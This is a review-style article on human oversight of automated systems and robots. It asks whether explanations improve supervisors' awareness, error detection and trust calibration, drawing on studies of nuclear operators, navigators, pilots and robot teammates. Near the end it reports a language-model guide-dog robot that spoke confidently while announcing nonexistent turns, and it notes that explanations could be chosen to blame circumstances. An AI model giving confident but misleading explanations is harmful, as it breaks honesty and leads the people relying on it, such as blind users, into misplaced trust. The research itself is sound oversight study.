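Only two experiments found the expected rise in workload. The others that reported workload found no change or a reduction. In one of the two, eye-tracking showed that people looked at a fuller display for longer at a time, which could reflect interest as well as effort. In the other, participants supervised a robot in a maze and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about six kinds of demand. The increase was mainly in "physical" demand, which the researchers attributed to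 the extra reading.

The results also depended on how people worked with the machine. When people accepted or refused its proposals, transparency tended to improve their decisions without adding to their workload, although only one of these experiments measured awareness. When people supervised a machine that was already acting, the results for awareness, workload and performance were moderately positive. When people only monitored a machine, the results were unclear, and only one of those experiments measured performance.

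The most realistic evidence in the review comes from licensed nuclear operators. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The first two made the automation of individual components more visible by showing each automatic controller's activity beside the equipment it controlled, and by adding messages and more detailed displays. The operators found the work less complex, responded faster to faults and detected more of them. Their ratings of their own awareness improved in the second experiment, where spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but not in the first, where the messages only identified the failed equipment.

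In the third experiment, software took the whole plant through a cold start, and separate displays listed the software's current step, alerts, and past and planned actions. The operators' awareness and workload stayed the same, but they noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch both the plant and the software, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the software had also taken over much more of the work, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the decline was due to the displays.

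Van de Merwe and colleagues found an encouraging trend in their review, but they could not calculate an average effect because many of the experiments reported their statistics too poorly. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Only five measured awareness, workload and performance together. The choice of test also affected the results. In an experiment with helicopter crews working with drones, a transparent display improved awareness on SAGAT, a test that pauses the task to question participants, but did not change how participants rated their own awareness.

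### Navigators understand more, but more slowly

After the review, the same researchers tested ship displays with 34 navigators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked them to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

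The design drew on earlier work with professional navigators, described in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision, and five navigators then helped develop the displays in workshops. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues) describes the aim as showing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, which closely matches the three SAT levels.

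Navigators had better situation awareness with the more transparent displays, and their workload did not increase. Complex traffic reduced their awareness and added to their workload whichever display they had, but with enough transparency they understood the system's reasoning as well as they did in simple traffic. This matters because a supervisor most needs to understand the system's reasoning when several vessels are close together.

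The dissertation also reports a partly negative effect on task performance. Navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in applying the approach to time-critical work. The experiment also left out much of a real supervisor's job, because the navigators had to interpret displays but did not have to notice a problem after hours of uneventful monitoring.

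### An army study whose figures contradict its conclusions

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about workload. They tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on four simultaneous computer tasks: putting out warning lights within five seconds, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and managing fuel. Software could take over any task when a model estimated that the pilot's workload was too high, and return it when the estimate fell. The software was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of about 80% on most tasks.

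Each pilot worked under four conditions, which varied in transparency and in who controlled the handover of tasks. In the two transparent conditions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and let the pilot adjust how the software made decisions. In the two opaque conditions, the pilot saw only the switches for each task. In the voluntary conditions, the software suggested a handover and the pilot decided. In the forced conditions, the software took over and returned tasks by itself.

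The report concludes that the transparent panel raised workload and that the opaque display improved pilots' comprehension and their projection of future events. It recommends opaque displays as the default in demanding flight. But the published averages support only the finding on comprehension.

| Measure (higher is better, except for workload) | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
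|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for putting out warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension questions, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Pilots rated their workload practically the same with both displays. A combined test of ten workload measures did find a difference, but this kind of test can't show which display was worse. Only two measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly on their own, and pilots did better on both with the transparent panel.

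Vogl and colleagues put minus signs in front of their performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The table above removes them. The most likely explanation for the contradiction between their text and figures is that the researchers later read the reversed scores as if higher were better, although their table may instead contain a labelling error. The text and figures also disagree on projection, whose scores were never reversed, and the study's conclusion credits transparency with "supporting projection". Until the researchers resolve these contradictions, the study is weak evidence that transparency overloads people.

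The effect of voluntary handover on comprehension is clearer. Pilots who decided when to hand over a task scored 0.85 and 0.82 on the comprehension questions, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the software decided. One question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which people naturally remember better if they pressed the switch themselves. Taking part in a decision may therefore keep a supervisor aware of it without any explanation.

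Handover also mattered more than transparency for trust. When the software decided on the handover, pilots spent more time watching the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of distrust, but the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly, and watching software that makes frequent mistakes may instead be good supervision.

This automation took over tasks on a screen and was not a robot. Its panel described the pilot's estimated workload rather than a machine's reasons for moving. Even if the panel did overload the pilots, it might still be worth showing why a ship is turning.

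### Why the results might differ

If Vogl and colleagues misread their scores, that would explain only part of the disagreement. Pilots still scored lower on comprehension with the transparent panel, while navigators scored higher with a transparent chart. Operators in the third nuclear experiment also detected less with more information. Four differences between the experiments could explain the remaining disagreement.

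The most obvious burden an explanation puts on a supervisor is the time it takes to read. Two ships on crossing courses usually take minutes to meet, so a navigator can afford a short delay to read the explanation. A pilot with five seconds to turn off a warning light has to take that time from another task. Even a supervisor who never intervenes loses track of one thing while reading about another.

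Display clutter also matters, and it depends on where information appears as well as how much there is. The navigators saw information about ships they were already judging, while the aviators had an extra panel at the side of the screen and the nuclear operators in the third experiment had extra displays. Each look at information in a separate place takes the supervisor's attention from the main task. The maze experiment suggests that text adds to the problem. None of these experiments tested the effect of layout directly by showing people identical information in two layouts.

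Experts can absorb a familiar symbol at a glance, but they may also need less explanation. The navigators knew the collision rules, and members of their profession had helped design the display. The aviators were experts at flying, but the workload panel was new to them and they had only brief training with it. Only four of the 17 experiments in the review used experts, and in two of those the participants classed as experts were car drivers.

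People can also learn some of a machine's reasoning before the work starts, when learning it doesn't distract them. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied an aid for avoiding collisions at sea. In earlier work, people had often ignored the aid when it told them to cross in front of another ship, because they had learned to turn right and pass behind. The researchers then built this rule into the aid and explained it in the instructions, and people followed its advice much more often. This result concerns compliance, not awareness, but it suggests that a live display doesn't have to explain rules that people already know the machine follows.

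The results may be mixed because only some of the explanations gave people information they needed for their task. In one experiment from the review, a robot gave messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve awareness, presumably because people had already worked that out. But the students who monitored the squad's robot could not have guessed that shelling or rough ground had damaged it, and the map zones made a large difference to their answers about the cause. The aviators' workload panel could help them predict when the software would act, but it could not help them answer a radio call.

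*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), a Delft University of Technology dissertation, argues that what a supervisor needs also depends on how autonomous the machine is and how much the person and the machine rely on each other. The cargo ship's supervisor could do without the reasoning for a routine turn, but would need it if the ship turned left across the ferry's path.

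Vogl and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, which would suit both cases. The chart could always show the planned turn and the expected passing distance, and add the reasoning when the supervisor selects the ferry. This design's weakness is that it relies on the supervisor to ask. If the ship turns because it has mistaken a buoy for a ferry, a supervisor who sees a normal-looking turn and a safe passing distance has no reason to select anything.

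## Do explanations help a supervisor catch the robot's mistakes?

Even if the supervisor selects the ferry and reads why the ship is turning, the turn may be wrong, and the supervisor still has to decide whether to allow it. In most experiments on this kind of decision, software proposes a plan and a person accepts or refuses it.

### Telling good advice from bad

Experimenters count two kinds of correct response, hits (correct advice accepted) and correct rejections (wrong advice refused), and two kinds of mistake, misses (correct advice refused) and false alarms (wrong advice accepted). The terms come from signal detection theory, and in these experiments the signal to detect is correct advice.

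The theory assumes that every proposal leaves the person with an impression of how sound it is. Correct proposals tend to leave a better impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap, and the person accepts anything above a certain threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the person tells correct advice from wrong, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, *c*, measures the person's threshold for accepting advice. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting and positive for someone who leans towards refusing.

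In a hypothetical example, a rover proposes 100 routes, 75 safe and 25 unsafe. Its supervisor judges them without seeing the rover's reasons, then judges a similar set with the reasons on the screen.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safe routes accepted, out of 75 | 60 | 66 |
| Unsafe routes refused, out of 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 81 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 | 1.18 + 0.25 = 1.43 |
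| Bias, *c* | −0.29 | −0.46 |

The explanations improve both accuracy and sensitivity, but the supervisor still sends the rover down ten unsafe routes. If refusing a safe route wastes one hour and accepting an unsafe one leads to 20 hours of repairs, the explanations reduce the total loss only from 215 hours to 209. A researcher who reported only accuracy and sensitivity would miss how small this reduction is and call the explanations a success.

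The supervisor's bias shifted further towards accepting, but the supervisor accepted no more unsafe routes than before. By the formulas, when *H* rises and *F* stays the same, *d*′ rises and *c* falls. The reasons made safe and unsafe routes easier to tell apart, and the supervisor used the whole improvement to accept more safe ones. A stricter supervisor with the same sensitivity of 1.43 could have accepted 60 safe routes, as before, and refused 18 unsafe ones, which would have cut the loss to 155 hours.

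When there are three safe routes for every unsafe one, a supervisor should lean towards accepting routes as long as accepting an unsafe one is less than three times as bad as refusing a safe one. In dangerous work, accepting an unsafe route is often far worse than that, and the supervisor should then lean towards refusing.

### The Western Australian experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly found the pattern in this example. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 imaginary missions. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the weights of these scores varied by mission. Hazards such as rain changed a vehicle's scores only if they lay on its path.

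Software called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed a hazard or miscalculated a hazard's effect.

Every student used two displays. The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each score. The high-transparency display added the Recommender's reasoning and predicted results, which are levels 2 and 3 of the SAT model. Bar charts showed each vehicle's final scores, the hazards the Recommender had counted and how much each hazard had raised or lowered the scores. An attentive student could catch a mistake by comparing the charts with the map. For example, if the Recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

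| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused (correct rejections) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. In a published *Correction*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) fixed a table in the original paper that had the two hit rates swapped. Over 100 missions, the fuller display led students to accept about four more correct proposals, but they still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones.

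In 20 earlier practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. The rates in the table imply that with the Recommender they were right 82.5% of the time using the low-transparency display and 86.5% using the high-transparency display. So the advice apparently improved their accuracy only when it came with reasons. When the advice was wrong, they chose correctly only 72% or 73% of the time, which suggests that it led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have found. This comparison is rough, because the practice missions were different and the students were still learning.

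Robots used in dangerous work should make mistakes much less often than the Recommender did. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied its reliability. Of their 193 participants, some worked with a Recommender that was 65% reliable and others with one that was 90% reliable. Half of each group saw only the Recommender's final scores, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them.

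Participants chose which vehicle to send and judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A hit required both answers to be right. Showing the calculation raised hits from 88% to 94%, and helped more when the Recommender was less reliable. It made no significant difference to correct rejections. Among participants who saw the calculation, those with the less reliable Recommender refused 76% of its wrong advice, compared with 65% for those with the more reliable one.

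That drop is worrying, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The wider test of whether reliability changed the effect of transparency on correct rejections was not significant, and each participant with the more reliable Recommender saw at most 12 wrong proposals. The experiment gives stronger evidence that explanations stopped people from dismissing good advice from an unreliable machine but didn't help them catch a reliable machine's occasional mistakes.

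### Showing how confident the machine is

If people rarely check advice that is usually right, the machine could indicate when checking is most worthwhile. The 2024 experiment also tested this by having the Recommender label each proposal "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for about half of the students, who learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, but they made no overall difference to hits, correct rejections, sensitivity, decision time, workload or trust.

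The students used the confidence labels. They refused 74% of wrong advice when it was labelled somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was labelled highly confident. The high-confidence label therefore made mistakes harder to catch, and confident mistakes are particularly dangerous. The students also accepted less of the correct advice when confidence was lower, which roughly cancelled out the benefit of refusing more wrong advice. The fuller display of reasons did not significantly change this pattern.

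A ship-steering experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no benefit. Fifty-six students used an aid that advised them which way to turn to avoid a collision, and half of them also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. Students who saw the percentage followed 60.6% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't. The difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that the percentage did harm. The two groups accepted correct advice at nearly the same rate, 76.2% with the percentage and 74.5% without it. These averages imply a *d*′ of only about 0.4 with the percentage and 0.6 without it, so neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong.

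The confidence percentages were not very helpful. The aid was always right on the easiest problems but showed 75% to 80% confidence. It was wrong 41% of the time on the hardest problems but still showed 65% to 69%. A student who trusted these numbers would have had little reason to treat the hardest problems differently, so the result is fairly weak evidence against confidence displays in general.

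Confidence ratings worked better in an experiment with pilots, where they separated right advice from wrong more clearly. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe this 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which tested an aid for dealing with ice in flight. The aid's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many refused all low-confidence advice, including some that was correct. In the Western Australian study, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so refusing it would have made the students less accurate.

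### Letting people choose, and reminding them to check

People might read explanations more carefully when they have asked for them, because they presumably want to use them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was now right 80% of the time. The researchers chose which display students saw in some missions, and the students chose in others.

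On average, students chose the high-transparency display for 41% of the missions, although it appeared immediately and cost them nothing. Thirty-three of the 161 students never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. That is a bad sign for dangerous work, where decisions that look easy can have serious consequences.

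Choosing the display did not improve accuracy compared with either fixed display. The high-transparency display did not significantly improve sensitivity overall in either experiment even when the researchers imposed it, so the option to choose it may have had little to offer.

The researchers pooled these two experiments with four others that used nearly the same task to see whether their earlier results still held. On average, high transparency increased hits and sensitivity, made decisions faster, reduced workload and raised trust. It also increased the bias towards agreeing, but did not improve correct rejections. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, given that it comes from six experiments, but all six were run by one research group and used one kind of task.

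*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested reminders to check in another experiment with uninhabited vehicles. When participants showed inappropriate trust, the software told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not improve accuracy or add to the benefits of transparency.

### When the automation fails

Results from a wider range of tasks are somewhat more encouraging. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis of transparency experiments in 2023. Short's 2026 master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports the average effects from that meta-analysis as standardised differences, like the Cohen's *d* values from the CW-Net study.

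| Effect of introducing or increasing transparency | Routine work | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |

Transparency reduced errors when the automation failed, but by less than half as much as in routine work. The reduction is still worthwhile, and larger than expected from the Western Australian results. Dependence also increased, which is harder to interpret, because errors should have risen if people were following a failing machine more often. The averages for errors and dependence may come from different experiments, or the failure category may include the recovery period, when using the machine again would be sensible.

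These averages combine very different designs. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the meta-analysis counted displays of raw data, confidence ratings and advance instructions as transparency, so one kind of display could account for much of the benefit. The results were less favourable in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, where Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

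### Why reasons may persuade more than they expose

An explanation of a wrong decision usually repeats the mistake that caused it. When the Recommender overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, its chart showed a score that left out the rain, and sometimes a green border around the wrong vehicle's bar, so the wrong choice looked well supported. The student could detect the error only by comparing the chart with the map and noticing that a symbol was missing. When the advice was right, the same chart saved the student some arithmetic and gave a good reason to accept. The display therefore made it easier to confirm correct advice than to refute wrong advice.

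People also have to decide whether checking is worth the effort. Theories of supervision predict that they look at information in proportion to what they expect to gain from it. If a machine is right nine times out of ten, most checks find nothing. In Gegoff's experiment, participants with the fuller display had more to look at but made correct decisions faster, in an average of 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0 for the others. They may have been reading the Recommender's calculation instead of doing their own.

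*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence because it recorded how often participants verified the automation's advice. When the automation was more transparent, they verified its advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have relied on the explanations instead of checking.

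This account is plausible but incomplete. Gegoff and colleagues note that their participants may have examined the reasons without understanding them, and suggest using eye-tracking to find out. If people don't look at the reasons, designers need to motivate them to look, but if they look and still miss the mistake, designers need to make it more visible.

Some mistakes don't show up in any explanation of the machine's reasoning. Short distinguishes errors of calculation from errors that arise because the world is hard to predict. If software miscalculates a snow forecast, the forecast will disagree with the data, and an attentive user can notice. But a forecast can also be wrong when the software has processed its data perfectly, and then the data will appear to support the wrong forecast.

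The rover with a dusty lens poses a similar problem, because a supervisor who looks only for gaps in its reasoning will find none.

### Experts, and displays that help people check

These results may not apply to professionals, because the participants were mostly students choosing between two options on a screen. They had at most a couple of hours' experience of the task, and no lives depended on their choices. Professionals know which kinds of mistake to expect and have more reason to look for them. The Western Australian researchers accept that novices differ from experts, and note that studies with experts in more realistic simulators have generally found better performance with transparency.

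Those studies don't settle the question, because the experts in them often supervised a machine that was already acting, or only monitored one, and did not have to judge separate pieces of advice. Some of the messages in Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments only told operators which equipment had failed, whereas a supervisor catching a robot's mistakes has to recognise that a working machine has made a bad choice.

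The most relevant test with experienced people comes from air traffic control. Wickens's 2021 talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes research by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, such as telling one to climb. A controller's usual radar screen shows aircraft from above and gives little sense of height. Half of the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes.

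The aid gave perfect advice for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought the aircraft into conflict with another nearby. People without the side view did much worse at this first failure than when the aid was right. The side view improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the drop in performance at the failure. Participants with the side view also scored higher on SAGAT, the test of situation awareness.

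This result suggests that a display can help people catch a machine's mistakes, but the side view didn't explain the aid's reasoning. It showed the controllers where the aircraft were, which would be useful even without an aid. Wickens counts it as transparency because it reveals the raw data behind the advice. For oversight, its main advantage over the Recommender's charts is that the aid's mistake didn't distort it, so the controllers could see the second aircraft that the aid had failed to allow for.

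The same feature may explain why CW-Net's display helped the driver who noticed the low value for "close to cyclist". The driver could see the cyclist through the windscreen, so the mismatch was obvious. Someone who saw only the dashboard would have had no reason to think the value was wrong.

A machine can also provide information without recommending anything. Wickens reports an experiment in which participants used a simulated robotic arm to move a load past obstacles. They steered by hand without guidance, steered by hand with a line on the screen to guide them, or used an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials with correct guidance, the software received the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The autopilot gave the best results in routine trials but the worst when the guidance was wrong. The line alone improved routine performance and did little harm when the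 guidance failed, perhaps because people who were still steering had to keep watching the arm.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that most experiments present the machine's reasons together with its recommendation, so the recommendation itself may cause some of the automation bias. They suggest it may be better to give people the information without a recommendation and let them decide. This is practical for choosing a vehicle before a mission, but less so for a ship or rover that has to keep moving while its supervisor thinks.

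Designers of such robots can still give supervisors something to check the explanation against. Supervisors could use the picture that Luckcuck and colleagues' Explainer would attach to its answer, but it would come from the rover's own camera, and dust on the lens might look like an obstacle to them too. A fixed camera on the wall of the store would be a better check because dust on the rover's lens wouldn't affect its view.

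## Do explanations lead people to trust a robot the right amount?

Supervisors cannot check every decision against a second camera, so they often have to accept or reject a robot's report without verifying it. That choice depends partly on trust, and researchers make three different claims about how explanations affect it. Explanations may raise trust, repair it after something goes wrong, or calibrate it to the robot's actual reliability.

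Suppose the nuclear rover's decisions are right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in dust, and it spends half its time in each. Its supervisor believes it is right 80% of the time in both conditions. One kind of explanation reassures the supervisor, and another shows the conditions in which the rover makes more mistakes.

| | Clear air | Dust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover's actual reliability | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
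| Supervisor's estimate without explanations | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Estimate with reassuring explanations | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Estimate with explanations that show weaknesses | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

The reassuring explanations make the supervisor's trust more accurate in clear air and less accurate in dust, so the average error stays at 17.5 percentage points. The other explanations cut the error to 5 points in both conditions. But a researcher who recorded only average trust would see it rise by 10 points with reassurance and fall by 2.5 points with the more useful explanations, and would probably recommend reassurance.

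Explanations meant to repair trust have the same problem. If the rover makes a bad turn in dust, the supervisor might lower their estimate of its reliability to 50% in all conditions. An explanation that restores the estimate to 80% everywhere corrects excessive suspicion in clear air, but in dust it replaces an estimate that was 10 points too low with one that is 20 points too high.

Testing the rover only in clear air would not distinguish the two kinds of explanation, because both raise the estimate to 90% there. An experiment can show calibration only if the robot is sometimes wrong and the researchers compare people's trust when it is right with their trust when it is wrong.

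*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) started from the theory that people trust a robot more accurately when they better understand how it decides. Earlier researchers had written explanations by hand, but this project generated them automatically for robots that scout ahead of a human teammate. In the companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, the explanations came from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and picks the action with the best expected result. These probabilities already provide a measure of the robot's uncertainty that could help a teammate decide when to trust it less.

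The 2016 paper cited evidence that explanations help "maintain trust" in a system that is less than 100% reliable. Maintaining trust in such a system is different from trusting it accurately. Many later experiments have also measured whether people maintained trust, even though their goal was accurate trust.

### More information, slightly more trust

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, showed 206 drivers computer-generated pictures of two journeys in a self-driving car, with a written account of what was happening. On a busy motorway, another car cut in and the self-driving car braked hard. On an empty suburban street, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason before a school came into view from behind some trees. Half the participants saw a simple display with a map and the car's speed. The others also saw all the data the car was processing and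 the action it recommended.

The fuller display raised trust a little. In the scene where the other car cut in, a random person with the fuller display would rate their trust higher than a random person without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the display had no effect. After each scene, participants also chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over the driving. The display significantly affected this choice in only one of the six scenes, when the car slowed down on the empty street. People with the fuller display left the car more control, perhaps because this was the only scene in which they couldn't see for themselves why it was slowing down.

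The car behaved sensibly in both journeys, so the extra trust was probably deserved. But the experiment can't show whether the same display would also have led people to trust a car that slowed down by mistake. Tanevska and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who thought the risk was low trusted a car most if it gave detailed reasons and least if it gave none. When people thought the risk was high, the order reversed. If that result holds generally, findings from low-risk situations may not apply to high-risk work, where supervisors matter most.

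### When silence does as well

The user study in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* analysed answers from 104 people, who read about three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of each decision. Another read shorter, contrastive explanations, which cover only why the robot chose one action over another. A third group, of a kind many such studies lack, read no explanations.

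| Median trust, from 1 to 5 | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| No explanations | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanations | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

People trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. Median trust was lowest with full explanations for both machines, although the paper swaps the two machines' medians between one passage and another.

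Participants also said whether the machine had done what it should. For two of the six decisions, people who had read full explanations were significantly less sure that it had than people who had read no explanation. Yet for both of these decisions, participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both kinds side by side.

The study treats both machines as trustworthy, which would make this doubt a mistake. The author suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence. Alternatively, a list of six reasons may give the reader six things to disagree with, which could be valuable if one were wrong. Since the machines made no planned errors, the study can't show whether the doubt came from healthy scepticism or confusion.

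Trust also depended partly on participants' general trust in technology, which correlated with their trust ratings at 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone.

### Repairing trust after a refusal

Robots can lose people's trust even when they do the right thing. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone and needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player could not see. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy", and the other half learned that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. In both groups, the robot came back after 30 seconds and behaved normally after that. Players regularly reported how much they trusted the robot during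 the game.

| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely in the group that received it, while the other group's trust remained well below its earlier level. Webb and colleagues suggest that players reacted emotionally to the rejection first and thought about the reason later. Rudeness may also partly explain the difference, since "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative.

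A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, is less encouraging. Scores fell by 6.4 points out of 100 among participants who were given no reason and by 5.8 points among those who were given one. This difference of 0.6 points is negligible, although Webb and colleagues treat the results as further evidence for explanations because only the larger fall was statistically significant.

It was appropriate for trust to recover here because the robot had a good reason. The same explanation might have repaired trust just as well if the robot had been stuck behind a door. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why in different ways. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A company that chose the explanations that best repaired trust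 would therefore have a reason to blame circumstances, whatever the real cause.

Trust that does not fully recover after a failure can be more accurate. *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 80 people did a simulated search-and-rescue task with a software agent that failed them partway through. The researchers varied how closely the person and the agent had to work together. Trust recovered fully except in teams that carried out some actions jointly, but those teams' trust best matched the agent's actual trustworthiness. Working jointly with the agent may have given people better evidence about it. These teams would have looked like failures in a study that measured only whether trust recovered.

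### A guide dog that never sounds unsure

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged robot guide dog that did make mistakes. Every few seconds, a language model turned data about nearby obstacles, and in some trials the planned route, into a spoken comment of at most eight words. Twelve people followed the robot along a corridor, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted but wearing eye masks. They heard comments about obstacles only, comments about obstacles and the route, or more frequent comments about both.

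The middle option scored highest for trust, at 3.81 out of 5. The more frequent comments scored 3.49, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nobody walked the route without comments, so the study can't show whether the comments raised trust.

Satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot were almost perfectly correlated (0.949), and Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But the trust questionnaire included items on how well the robot communicated, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. People who simply liked the robot would also have given high ratings on both questionnaires.

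In both versions that covered the route, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. Its object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions. Yet both visually impaired participants praised the robot's definite way of speaking, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that explanations from language models can be both convincing and misleading. Blind people are particularly exposed to this risk because they can't look to see whether the corridor turns.

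The comments could help with calibration because some of them announced movements that people could check. A person holding the harness can feel whether an announced turn happens. Participants said their trust grew when the robot announced a movement and then made it, and one sighted participant became less satisfied after noticing that the robot's words and movements didn't match. These forecasts give people regular evidence about how far to believe the robot, which a reason for a past action usually doesn't. Young and colleagues did not compare trust after accurate forecasts with trust after false ones, so it is unknown whether people used this evidence well.

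### People who trust more do not necessarily rely more

These results all concern what people said, but *The Influence of Adapting an Agent’s Explanation Style*, a master's thesis by Kap (2022), also recorded what people did. Forty-six people led a simulated search-and-rescue team in which robots found survivors and obstacles and gave advice, for example on whether to clear a blocked entrance. For one group, the robots explained themselves in the styles that respondents to a preliminary survey had ranked as most suitable for a team leader, and for the other, they picked styles at random. Both groups received the same amount of information.

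| Measure | Adapted style | Random style | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.32 | 4.84 | Yes |
| Feeling of understanding the robot, from 1 to 7 | 5.99 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Survivors saved | 36.2% | 34.4% | No |
| Situation awareness, out of 100 | 83.9 | 82.1 | No |
| Times the leader followed the robot's advice | 4.70 | 6.17 | Yes |

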